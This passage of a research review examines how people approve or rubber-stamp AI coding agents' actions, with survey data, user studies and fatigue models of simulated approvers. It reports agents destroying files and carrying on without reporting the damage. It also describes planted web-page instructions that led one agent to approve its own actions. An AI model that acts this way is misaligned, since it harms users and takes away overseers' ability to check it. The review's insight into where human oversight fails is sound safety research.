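Auto mode doesn't remove the person completely. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Testers rarely caught dangerous commands late in a long session, but auto mode users may read more carefully at that point, because they haven't just clicked through 50 routine prompts and a run of blocked actions is a sign that something is wrong. An experiment with planted commands could test this.

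### Why people stop reading

These findings fit earlier research on automation. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". She pointed out that automating the routine parts of a job leaves people to supervise the machine, with less of the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor reliable automation less closely, and that they may follow its recommendations instead of looking for information themselves, a tendency called automation bias. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings from security research, in which people paid less attention to security warnings as they saw more of them, an effect called habituation, and Android users showed limited attention to and understanding of app permissions.

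Automation bias and habituation probably both affect approvals. A developer whose agent has made 50 sensible requests has some reason to trust the next one, but may also have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic's experiment can't separate these effects because nearly all of the requests before the dangerous one were presumably both sensible and repetitive.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use coding agents, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

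The survey answers also suggest that people give some requests more attention than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. More than half said they would never grant access to sensitive data or full administrator rights. If people behave this way at work, they should catch an obvious request to delete everything more often than a subtle one. But Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, and most testers approved them. The testers and the survey respondents are different people, and someone can read a command carefully without seeing the danger. Still, the gap between 47.7% and 13.6% is a reason to doubt what people say about how careful they are.

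*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, not the Wu and colleagues behind HAS-Bench) is a larger survey that asked whether people who review an agent's code carefully also review its actions carefully. Code and actions need separate checks because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. The survey analysed answers from 203 developers about how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands, reading secret files and connecting to outside services.

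| Group | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 64% (130 of 203) |
| Reviewed most or all generated code carefully | 61% (64 of 105) |
| Reviewed code less carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Knew of none | 43% (20 of 46) |

The difference between careful and less careful code reviewers is small enough to be chance. The difference between people who knew about incidents and those who didn't is larger, and those who knew approved more actions. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey still can't show that knowing about incidents makes anyone careless, because the same pattern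 would appear if some respondents select more options on any questionnaire.

Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not report using more safeguards to compensate. For most types of action, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems said they approved without close review more often than the others did. A researcher who simulates a cautious approver for a safety-critical setting would assume the opposite.

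Approving without close review isn't always a mistake. A developer whose agent works in an isolated copy of the project may risk little by approving a harmful command. The researchers recruited partly through social media and discarded most of the 583 submissions, 251 of them because respondents had answered too quickly. The percentages are therefore rough, but the comparison between code review and action approval is more reliable because the same people answered both questions.

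Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what it should have done. Participants were asked to approve each action, left the review to a model, or wrote rules in advance. The written rules stopped fewer of the excessive actions than either alternative. For most of the rules, participants had chosen "ask", so they still had to decide while the agent was working, and they explicitly approved most of the excessive actions.

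### Careful checks that miss the fault

People also approve faulty work for reasons other than inattention. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, and a coding agent wrote the code. The researchers chose the agent's output in advance. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

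In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal the mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The researchers followed how far each attempt got:

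| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all of these stages. Most failures came from checks that were too general, such as running the same example again. In five cases, participants had the evidence on the screen but didn't realize what it meant. A log of their activity would have looked like good supervision, because they were testing code and asking questions.

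Participants were also overconfident, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a simulated approver with one fixed catch rate would hide differences between tasks as well as between people.

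People seemed more alert just after the agent had visibly failed. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this finding suggestive because the second group included only six people. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

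Learning their results had a clearer effect. Halfway through, participants found out how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may have helped, but one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. People don't behave normally once they expect planted errors, so the first-half figure is probably the better guide to everyday work. Even 28% may be too high, because two-thirds of the tasks contained faulty code and participants could spend several minutes on each one.

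### Do better displays help?

If people miss errors because the information is hard to use, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used the ordinary interface, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the correct answer.

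In the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked people whether finished answers were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized 9 of 23 wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because a sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong price.

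The third study compared the ordinary display with an improved one built around the specification. Each of 12 new participants judged two right answers and two wrong answers with each display.

| | Ordinary display | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
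| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the second and third rows are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. The improved display didn't raise the catch rate, and the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. People found errors about 40 seconds faster, but they became more confident when they were wrong. With the improved display, they were slightly more confident about the wrong answers they accepted (4.82) than about the right ones (4.71), so their confidence didn't indicate whether they had missed an error.

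With 24 wrong answers per display, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. The researchers built the checklist from the agent's own account of its work, as an automatic version of the display would. If the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside that requirement. These false ticks may explain why people felt surer without being more accurate.

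An experiment that measured only time and user confidence would have made the improved display look like a clear success. A simulated approver that reads every line could be just as misleading, because it would find the same errors however long or confusing the display was.

### What the prompt leaves out

The displays in these studies describe what the agent did, but a permission prompt often contains only the command the agent wants to run, and the command may not reveal its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing their access to files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Some of the examples would be hard for even an attentive user to catch. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the command didn't mark the symbol as an ordinary character, so the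 computer read it as the user's home directory and deleted that instead.

A request to run "cargo build", the usual way to build a program in the Rust language, looks even more innocent. If the project depends on a package that an attacker has tampered with, the build can read the user's login keys and change the computer's settings. The approval prompt wouldn't show this. Anthropic's testers failed to refuse clearly dangerous commands, so they would presumably do worse with this one. An oracle in a simulation can recognise the request as harmful because the researcher has already labelled it that way.

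Zhong and colleagues classified 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as demonstrated attacks. Of these 207, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In the reports that covered recovery, 40% of users couldn't fully recover what they had lost, so the harm from a false accept can far outweigh the time it saves. In the reports that included the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, so users can't rely on it to tell them about the damage.

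These percentages don't show how often agents cause harm or how often users approve it. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a lost temporary file, and they can't report harm they never discover. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports that mentioned when they noticed, but that figure is probably too high because it leaves out undiscovered harm.

The researchers propose letting the user review the effects of commands instead of the commands themselves. Their file system, YoloFS, records what each command does to the user's files and holds back the changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, the agent saw the unwanted changes and undid them. In the other three, the agent judged that the changes fit its goal, so only the user's final review could stop them. That review would probably be easier than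 judging a command in advance, because the user could see which files had changed. But the user would still have to find a plausible mistake in finished work, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants found fewer than half of the silent defects.

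## What do people do when they plan and work alongside an agent?

An approval prompt offers two choices, but someone working alongside an agent can also rewrite its plan, take over the browser or change their mind halfway through. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with both simulated users and real people, which makes it useful for seeing how much of this behavior a simulated user reproduces.

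### How Magentic-UI involves its user

When the user types a request, a lead agent called the Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of plain-language steps and assigns each step to a specialized agent. For example, to make a spreadsheet of recent papers on computer use, a browsing agent finds the papers and a coding agent builds the file. The user can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, or describe the change in a message. Work starts only when the user accepts the plan, and the user must also accept any new plan the Orchestrator makes later.

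Mozannar and colleagues expected plan editing to clear up ambiguity and let users add what they know about the task. They also thought users might plan better than the agent, and that knowing what it was going to do would let users watch it less closely.

To request help, the Orchestrator treats the user as another team member, with a written description of what that member can do. According to the description, the user sees the same browser but can't write code, and the other agents should do their best before asking for help. The researchers chose this wording by trying out the system, because nobody has data on the right moment to interrupt. They suggest using simulated users to tune it. But tuning with a simulated user that doesn't mind interruptions would favour wording that produces more of them, unless the researchers penalised each one.

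Magentic-UI's approval gate, the action guard, uses a language model to judge doubtful actions, such as clicking a button. The model has instructions to require the user's approval before the agent submits a form, sends an email or makes a purchase, and in uncertain cases.

The researchers also tried 24 attacks and risky requests on the system, and none succeeded with the default settings. In 17 of the 22 they describe individually, the agent asked for permission or for acceptance of a new plan. For example, when told to read a private login key, it asked first. Even if the user had agreed, the attempt would have failed, because the agent worked in an isolated environment that didn't contain the key. The test is good evidence that the isolation works, but it doesn't show whether a person would have refused. When the researchers disabled the protections, instructions planted in web pages got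 the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions.

### The simulated user on 162 questions

The first section gave the success rates from the simulated test on GAIA. The table adds how often the system used its simulated user, with approximate counts calculated from the published percentages:

| | No user | User played by o4-mini, a stronger model | User played by GPT-4o with a human-written solution plan |
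|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30.3% (49) | 42.6% (69) | 51.9% (84) |
| Tasks in which the system asked for help | n/a | 4.3% (7) | 10% (16) |
| Average requests in those tasks | n/a | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Tasks in which the simulated user supplied the final answer | n/a | not reported | 18% (29) |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that light human feedback can improve results with a fraction of the effort of doing the work by hand. The system's requests for help can't explain most of the gain, so their low number is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. The simulated user with the solution plan added 35 correct answers, but the system asked for help in only about 16 tasks. Even if help turned a failure into a success in every one of those tasks, at least 19 of the extra answers came from something else. They could have come from comments on the plan, from answers that the simulated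 user supplied itself, or partly from chance. The same calculation for o4-mini leaves at least 13 of 20 extra answers that the requests can't explain.

The 10% figure also leaves out most of the work a person would do. A real user would have to read the plan before each task, including those where the agent never asked for help. In the 18% of tasks where the system gave no final answer, the person would have to produce one. The simulated user had no browser or other tools, but it could use the solution plan. A person without that solution plan would have to do the research.

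These runs provide no evidence about the approval gate. Mozannar and colleagues say that the simulated user commented on plans, helped when asked and supplied answers, but they report no approvals or refusals. They also don't say whether the action guard was on, and their automated tests can approve every action. GAIA would be a weak test of the guard anyway. For example, one question requires calculating a check digit from an ID number in a plant database, and looking up that number involves little that a user would want to refuse.

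### Twelve people with three tasks each

The researchers then watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. None had used it before, though most had recently used some kind of research agent. After a demonstration, each person ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, saving a website's tuna appetizer recipes to a file, and working out the savings from annual aquarium passes. The set-up closely matches that of the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and the two teams overlap, so both accounts may describe the same sessions.

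| What participants did or said | Participants (of 12) | The simulated user on GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a plan before it ran, usually to add preferences | 7 | Commented on plans, but each question had one correct answer, so preferences didn't matter |
| Changed the plan while the agent was working | 10 | Had no way to step in unless asked |
| Saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart | 6 | Made no reported approval decisions |
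| Wanted more clarifying questions | 5 | Had no stated view on interruptions |
| Wanted to run tasks in the background | 5 | Was always available |
| Trusted a result despite doubts about how the agent got it | 3 | Had no reported role in checking finished answers |

The numbers come from what people said and did in the sessions and interviews, so they show how many raised a point, not how many would agree with it.

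Participants contributed information that no solution plan contains. Some edits reflected their tastes, and others corrected the agent's assumptions about them. In one case, the agent had looked up aquarium prices on the assumption that the participant didn't live in Washington State. The agent didn't always follow changes participants made during the task. One participant complained that it seemed to have "a set idea" of what to do and ignored an option they had added.

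Participants complained about both too many interruptions and too few. Half thought they shouldn't need to approve adding an item to the cart because it carried little risk. Two others preferred more approvals than strictly necessary, and several wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after asking for the change themselves. Five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague, such as whether a person looking for a restaurant was vegan. Two preferred several questions at once. Penalizing every interruption equally would ignore these differences.

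Four participants wanted an option at the action guard besides approving or refusing. This would matter for any simulated approver, because an answer like "yes, but with the other card" is neither an approval nor a refusal.

Participants also accepted work that they had reason to doubt. One received five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. That may be sensible for somebody planning dinner, although the task would fail under automatic scoring. Another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." That is closer to rubber-stamping, because a wrong price would make the whole calculation wrong.

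People's help didn't always work. Two participants took over to get past a CAPTCHA but couldn't. Two participants also found it hard to resume a task after attending to something else.

The participants gave the system an average usability score of 74.6 out of 100. Nine of the 12 found it easy to use, but only five said they would use it often. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure productivity, which would take a long-term controlled trial of people working with and without the system.

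### Preferences that a question brings out

A simulated user is normally given all its preferences at the start, and the agent has to find them out. Real people may decide what they want only when somebody asks. This causes problems for programmers when an agent makes design choices for them in a long plan that they barely read.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding assistant that asks the programmer yes-or-no questions about the design. It keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit, and writes tests for each answer to check the finished code. In the paper's example, a developer is adding access controls to a website for reviewing conference papers, and the assistant asks whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. This reminds him that he also wants to hide authors' names from reviewers, which he hadn't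 mentioned. A simulated user given only his original request could answer the question, but would have no reason to add the second requirement.

In an experiment, 14 programmers added features to an existing program, once with Aporia and once with an ordinary planning agent. Their understanding of what the code did was more accurate when they used Aporia. A test with a simulated user would miss this benefit of asking questions, because it measures whether the agent finished the job and not whether the person understands the result.

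In the study's pilot tests, people felt overwhelmed when too many questions appeared at once and had nothing to do when there were too few. The researchers settled on showing five at a time, whereas a language model could read 50 without difficulty.

### When editing makes the plan worse

People can also make a good plan worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people recruited online. (This is a different He from the one behind PACT, the household robot study.) An assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo planned and carried out six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, in a simulated environment. The researchers chose three tasks with good initial plans and three with flawed ones.

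There were four groups of participants. One let the assistant plan and act on its own. Another supervised its actions, and could accept each one, give feedback or specify a different one. A third could edit the plan but had no control over the actions, and the last could both edit the plan and supervise the actions.

| | Assistant alone | Person supervises actions | Person edits plan | Person does both |
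|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Average plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results, all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (good plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

None of the overall differences in correct results was statistically significant, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, but the software turned each step into a single action, so the second transaction never happened. The tutorial had explained this rule, and people who could edit the plan could have fixed the plan by splitting the step, but only 10% to 13% of them got the right result. Supervising the actions didn't help, because people couldn't add a missing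 step once work had begun.

Editing the plan significantly worsened results on the alarm task, where the original plan had been right. The plan for the Japan task was also right, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who supervised the assistant's actions on that task did significantly better, though more than three-quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

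Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. Some participants complained of too much detail, so they may have deleted steps to simplify the plans, but a deleted step could easily contain something the assistant needed.

Even when the plan had the top rating, the assistant got 235 of 717 cases wrong, nearly always because it filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Accepting a plan is therefore a poor substitute for checking the actions that follow.

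### Trusting the good and the bad plans alike

He, Demartini and Gadiraju also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Editing didn't make people better at telling good plans from bad ones, though the researchers had expected it to. In all four groups, trust matched the plan's quality about half the time.

Among the 127 people who couldn't edit, an average of 13% distrusted each flawed plan and 13% distrusted each good one. In the terms used for approvals, their catch rate equaled their false-alarm rate, so their distrust didn't distinguish flawed plans from good ones. They were right half the time, as a script that trusted every plan would have been.

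This comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan could still work. The credit card plan had a middling rating, but the assistant working alone got the right result 78% of the time. The currency plan failed every time for people who couldn't edit it, and only about 16% of them distrusted it. Anthropic's testers refused a similar share of dangerous commands (13.6%), although the participants here were answering a question about trust and couldn't refuse anything.

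People who edited the plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They were also less confident in the plans, and they did not become more accurate.

The study may still make human involvement look slightly better than it is. The researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. In a separate analysis, they left out the cases where editing had made the plan worse, and the group that did both then reached 58%. The study also used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. A newer one would probably write better plans, leaving people fewer flaws to fix and more good plans to make worse.

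The simulated user with a solution plan raised Magentic-UI's success rate by 21.6 points. In this study, people who both edited and supervised raised the success rate by 2 points. The tasks, models and interfaces all differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much a simulated user overstates the benefit of human help. But unlike the simulated user, these participants had no solution plan to consult.

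### Doing some of the steps yourself

In the studies so far, the person mainly directs the agent's work. In Cocoa, a 2025 system for scientific research by Feng and colleagues, the person can also do some of it. The researcher and the agent write a plan together, and either can carry out each step. Mozannar and colleagues point out that, unlike in Magentic-UI, the agent can't hand a step to the person partway through, and the plan is fixed after the planning stage. The researcher therefore has to foresee which steps will need a person. A simulated user for testing such a system would have to be able to do the researcher's share of the work, and any gain would depend on how well it did that work.

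*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMBIPOM, which shows the plan as a diagram of linked steps. The study had 13 participants from an industrial research lab, who each answered eight questions that needed a mix of calculation, coding and searching. The initial plans could contain errors, and participants had to repair them and get the right answer.

A participant could edit the diagram by hand or send a message asking the model to rewrite the whole plan. For half the questions, they could also ask the model to rewrite only selected steps, or to merge or split steps. The plans were slightly better without these extra tools, contrary to what the researchers expected. The merge and split commands reduced mental effort, but the tool for rewriting selected steps was harder to use well because people had to pick exactly the right part of the plan and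 describe the change.

People typically sent a message to make a broad change, then fixed the details by hand. Ten of the 13 reviewed the plan before running it, and the other three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. Like the first group, the simulated user in the GAIA test comments on the plan first. Running a flawed plan on purpose would look careless in such a test, but it is reasonable when a failed attempt takes only a minute.

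The participants were sceptical at first, with an average trust in language models of 3.6 on a 7-point scale and a stronger habit of checking answers (5.3). Yet during sessions of 70 to 171 minutes, the researchers saw them check less over time and accept plausible results that they would have examined earlier. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, but the participants also came to trust the merge and split commands more with experience, which could have had the same effect.

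### Instructions that are always right

The same researchers also tested, without people, how well a model carries out feedback. They damaged 200 good plans in various ways to produce 1,150 faulty ones. Each faulty plan came with a written instruction to undo the damage, such as to merge two steps that should have been one.

These instructions are realistic in form. Of the 178 messages that participants had sent to AMBIPOM, 169 told the model what to change, and only nine described a problem and left the solution to the model. But the benchmark's instructions are always correct, so it measures how well a model follows correct instructions. The people who edited the alarm plan in the earlier study were just as specific, and some of their changes were wrong.

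Participants disliked sending messages about the whole plan, which they saw as rolling dice, because the model might change parts they wanted to keep. In the benchmark, though, rewriting the whole plan left 97% to 100% of the steps that weren't meant to change as they were. On the arithmetic tasks, it produced a right answer 84% of the time, compared with 54.5% when the model saw and rewrote only the selected steps. A developer who relied on the benchmark would therefore recommend the option that participants trusted least. The benchmark's instructions for rewriting a whole plan named the exact steps to change, which probably made the task easier for the model than working from people's own messages. Participants may also have remembered the few bad rewrites and overestimated the risk.

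### A researcher in the user's chair

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for supervising agents that operate desktop software by looking at the screen. If the agent clicks the wrong menu, the user can edit the remaining steps of the plan, type a correction or draw on a screenshot to mark the right place. The system then proposes changes only to the steps it hasn't yet carried out, so the user doesn't lose finished work.

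Six people with experience of agents or automation tools tried an early version, with an interface error the researchers had added on purpose. All six found marking a screenshot more precise than describing a location in words. Most had trouble judging whether the agent was making progress, especially when it repeated an action and little changed on the screen. They also expected the system to notice when it was stuck.

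The researchers then took 38 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop and browser tasks, that a Claude model had reportedly failed. PLOVER completed 12 of them without any help. The first author of the paper stepped in as the user for the other 26, with these results:

| Result without help | Tasks | Full success with help | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
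| Failure | 16 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The author intervened about twice per task. A typed correction took less than 15 seconds, and a marked screenshot took less than 30. In one correction, the author told the agent to use the supplier menu on the left instead of the archived list.

Venkatesan and colleagues describe this as an upper bound, not as what a typical user would achieve. They wanted to know whether the failures could be repaired at all, so an expert who knows the system is a sensible choice.

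The result still somewhat overstates the benefit of help, because the researchers didn't rerun the 26 tasks without it. Twelve of the 38 supposed failures had already succeeded on a fresh run, though with a different system, and some of the other 26 would probably have gone better on another attempt without help.

The short correction times also leave out the time before the correction. Before typing 15 seconds' worth of advice, the author had to follow the agent's work and notice that something had gone wrong, which most of the six participants had struggled to do.

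## How can a simulated approver be made to err and tire like a person?

To test an approval gate without people, a researcher needs a rule that accepts or refuses each request. The rule can be a script that accepts everything or an oracle that refuses exactly the harmful requests. Researchers have also built several approvers that fall between these two, each based on different assumptions about how people behave.

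### Mistakes at a fixed rate

The simplest fallible approver makes mistakes at random. It refuses each harmful request with a probability equal to the catch rate, and each harmless one with a probability equal to the false-alarm rate. To imitate Claude Code users, a researcher might set the catch rate at 13.6%, the figure for Anthropic's testers, and the false-alarm rate at 3%, about the highest it could be if users approve 97% of requests.

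An average catch rate can hide large differences between people. A rate of 13.6% could mean that everybody catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, or that 13.6% of people catch all of them and the rest catch none. If an agent makes five dangerous requests in a session, the approver would stop at least one in 52% of sessions in the first case and 13.6% in the second. Anthropic planted only one command per tester, so its results fit either case.

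A browser game gives some idea of how much approvers differ. Players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands are threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed a third of the threats. Players approved everything in 7% of plays and caught every threat in 35.2%.

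A play lasted about ten commands on average, with three or four threats. If every player had caught each threat with the same two-thirds probability, about 24% would have caught them all and about 2% would have missed them all. Real players' results varied more, though differences in the length of plays probably explain part of this. A more realistic simulation would give each simulated person a different catch rate and include a few who approve everything.

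### Mistakes that depend on the request

The kind of command also made a large difference in the game:

| Command | Harmful? | How often players got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting the whole disk | Yes | 11.7% approved it |
| Lasting changes, such as adding a scheduled job | Yes | 23.8% |
| Sending data to unknown servers or running unknown code | Yes | 33.4% |
| Three familiar-looking project scripts with a harmful payload (part of the group above) | Yes | 52.5% |
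| Reading stored login details | Yes | 35.0% |
| Deleting the project's build folder | No | 45% refused it |
| Switching to the company's own package server | No | 59% refused it |

Players were more likely to refuse a command that looked destructive, whether or not it was harmful, and more likely to approve the familiar scripts. The game displayed the scripts' contents just above the approval prompt, but 64.7% of players still approved one that visibly sent data to an outside server.

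A method for simulating fraud analysts produces this pattern. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, worked on learning to defer, in which a program decides whether to judge a case itself or pass it to a human expert. Their system, DeCCaF, shares out suspicious bank-account applications among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. Each analyst's chance of error depends on the application:

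chance of refusing a legitimate application = σ(β₀ − αs)

chance of accepting a fraudulent one = σ(β₁ + αs)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The score s combines the application's details with a fraud-detection model's rating, and in effect measures how legitimate the application looks to that analyst. β₀ and β₁ set the basic rates of the two errors, and α sets how much s affects them.

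The same formula could describe an approver of agent actions. With invented values of −1 for both βs and 1 for α, it gives:

| How the request looks | s | Harmless request refused | Harmful request approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | −1 | 50% | 12% |
| Neutral | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| Routine | 1 | 12% | 50% |

These values come close to the game's figures for destructive-looking commands and for the disguised scripts.

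The analysts in DeCCaF are synthetic. Alves and colleagues drew each analyst's average cost of mistakes at random, then chose β₀ and β₁ to match. In their central scenario, where missing a fraud costs about 17 times as much as refusing a legitimate customer, the analysts catch about 83% of frauds and refuse about 28% of legitimate applications. Claude Code users refuse far fewer harmless requests than that, so anyone using this method to simulate them would need to refit it.

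DeCCaF also limits how many cases each analyst can take in a period such as a day. Within that limit, an analyst's last case gets as much care as the first.

### Mistakes that increase with the workload

FALCON, also from research on learning to defer, removes the assumption that experts stay equally good all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point to evidence from psychology and medicine, including a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than triple the usual 50. (This Zhang is not the one behind the robot hazard benchmark.) Their simulated expert warms up and then tires. If n is the number of cases the expert has handled, accuracy follows two formulas:

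during warm-up: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / cases needed to warm up)²

afterwards: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here, m is the point at which accuracy has fallen halfway from the peak to the floor, and k is how steeply it falls. In a session of 100 cases, one example expert starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% after 5 cases, drops to 85% by about the 38th and then approaches 70%. Experts tire only from the cases they handle, and they recover completely between sessions but not during them.

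FALCON uses reinforcement learning to learn when to use the expert, based on the case and how many the expert has already handled. It was more accurate than methods that assume a constant expert, on tasks such as classifying photographs and tissue slides. All the experts were simulated, with parameters drawn from ranges the researchers chose. For photographs in 100 categories, for example, the floor on the expert's accuracy was between 40% and 50%. The result therefore shows that a system can benefit from allowing for fatigue if people tire in roughly this way, but not that they do.

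FALCON's experts also err in a way that doesn't suit a permission prompt, because they pick one of the wrong categories at random. With only two choices, approve or refuse, an expert who is 70% accurate would approve 30% of harmful requests and refuse 30% of harmless ones. Fatigue would therefore make such an approver refuse more harmless requests, but the usual worry is that tired people approve everything. To simulate rubber-stamping, the program has to refuse a smaller share of harmful requests as the workload grows, without refusing a larger share of harmless ones.

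### Oversight Has a Capacity

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the idea to the actions of coding agents and credits it to FALCON and DeCCaF. The test uses 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text or a harmless command that looks alarming. Turan labelled 42 safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counts the last two groups (83 actions) as dangerous.

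A guard, made up of fixed rules and a language model, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and a simulated reviewer handles the rest. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action at the nth review is:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate falls to 50% by the 50th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. Under this formula, the reviewer never refuses a safe action by mistake, so safe actions only add to the workload.

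Turan then varied the threshold and measured the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard let them run or because the reviewer missed them:

| Capacity (C) | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best threshold | Danger that gets through at that threshold | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
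| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the formula gives an average catch rate over the whole session of 48% if the reviewer is sent all 125 actions and about 65% if sent 80. Sending fewer actions therefore lets fewer dangerous ones through, if those the guard allows without review are mostly harmless.

Turan chose the fatigue curve's shape, slope and floor without fitting them to anybody's behaviour, and describes the result as a consequence of the assumed fatigue that still needs a study with people. A reviewer who tires steeply enough will always do better with a shorter queue if the guard can recognize some of the harmless actions, but how much better depends on the assumed numbers.

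Some of the exact figures also depend on the list of actions. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through it, the formula would let 52% of them through at full review with a capacity of 25. Turan's result is 57%, so more of the dangerous actions probably came late, when the reviewer was tired. Counting all 83 as dangerous also makes the reviewer look worse, because the 52 that need approval include actions, such as deploying to a test server, that a careful person might have good reason to approve.

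### Using the testers' catch rates instead

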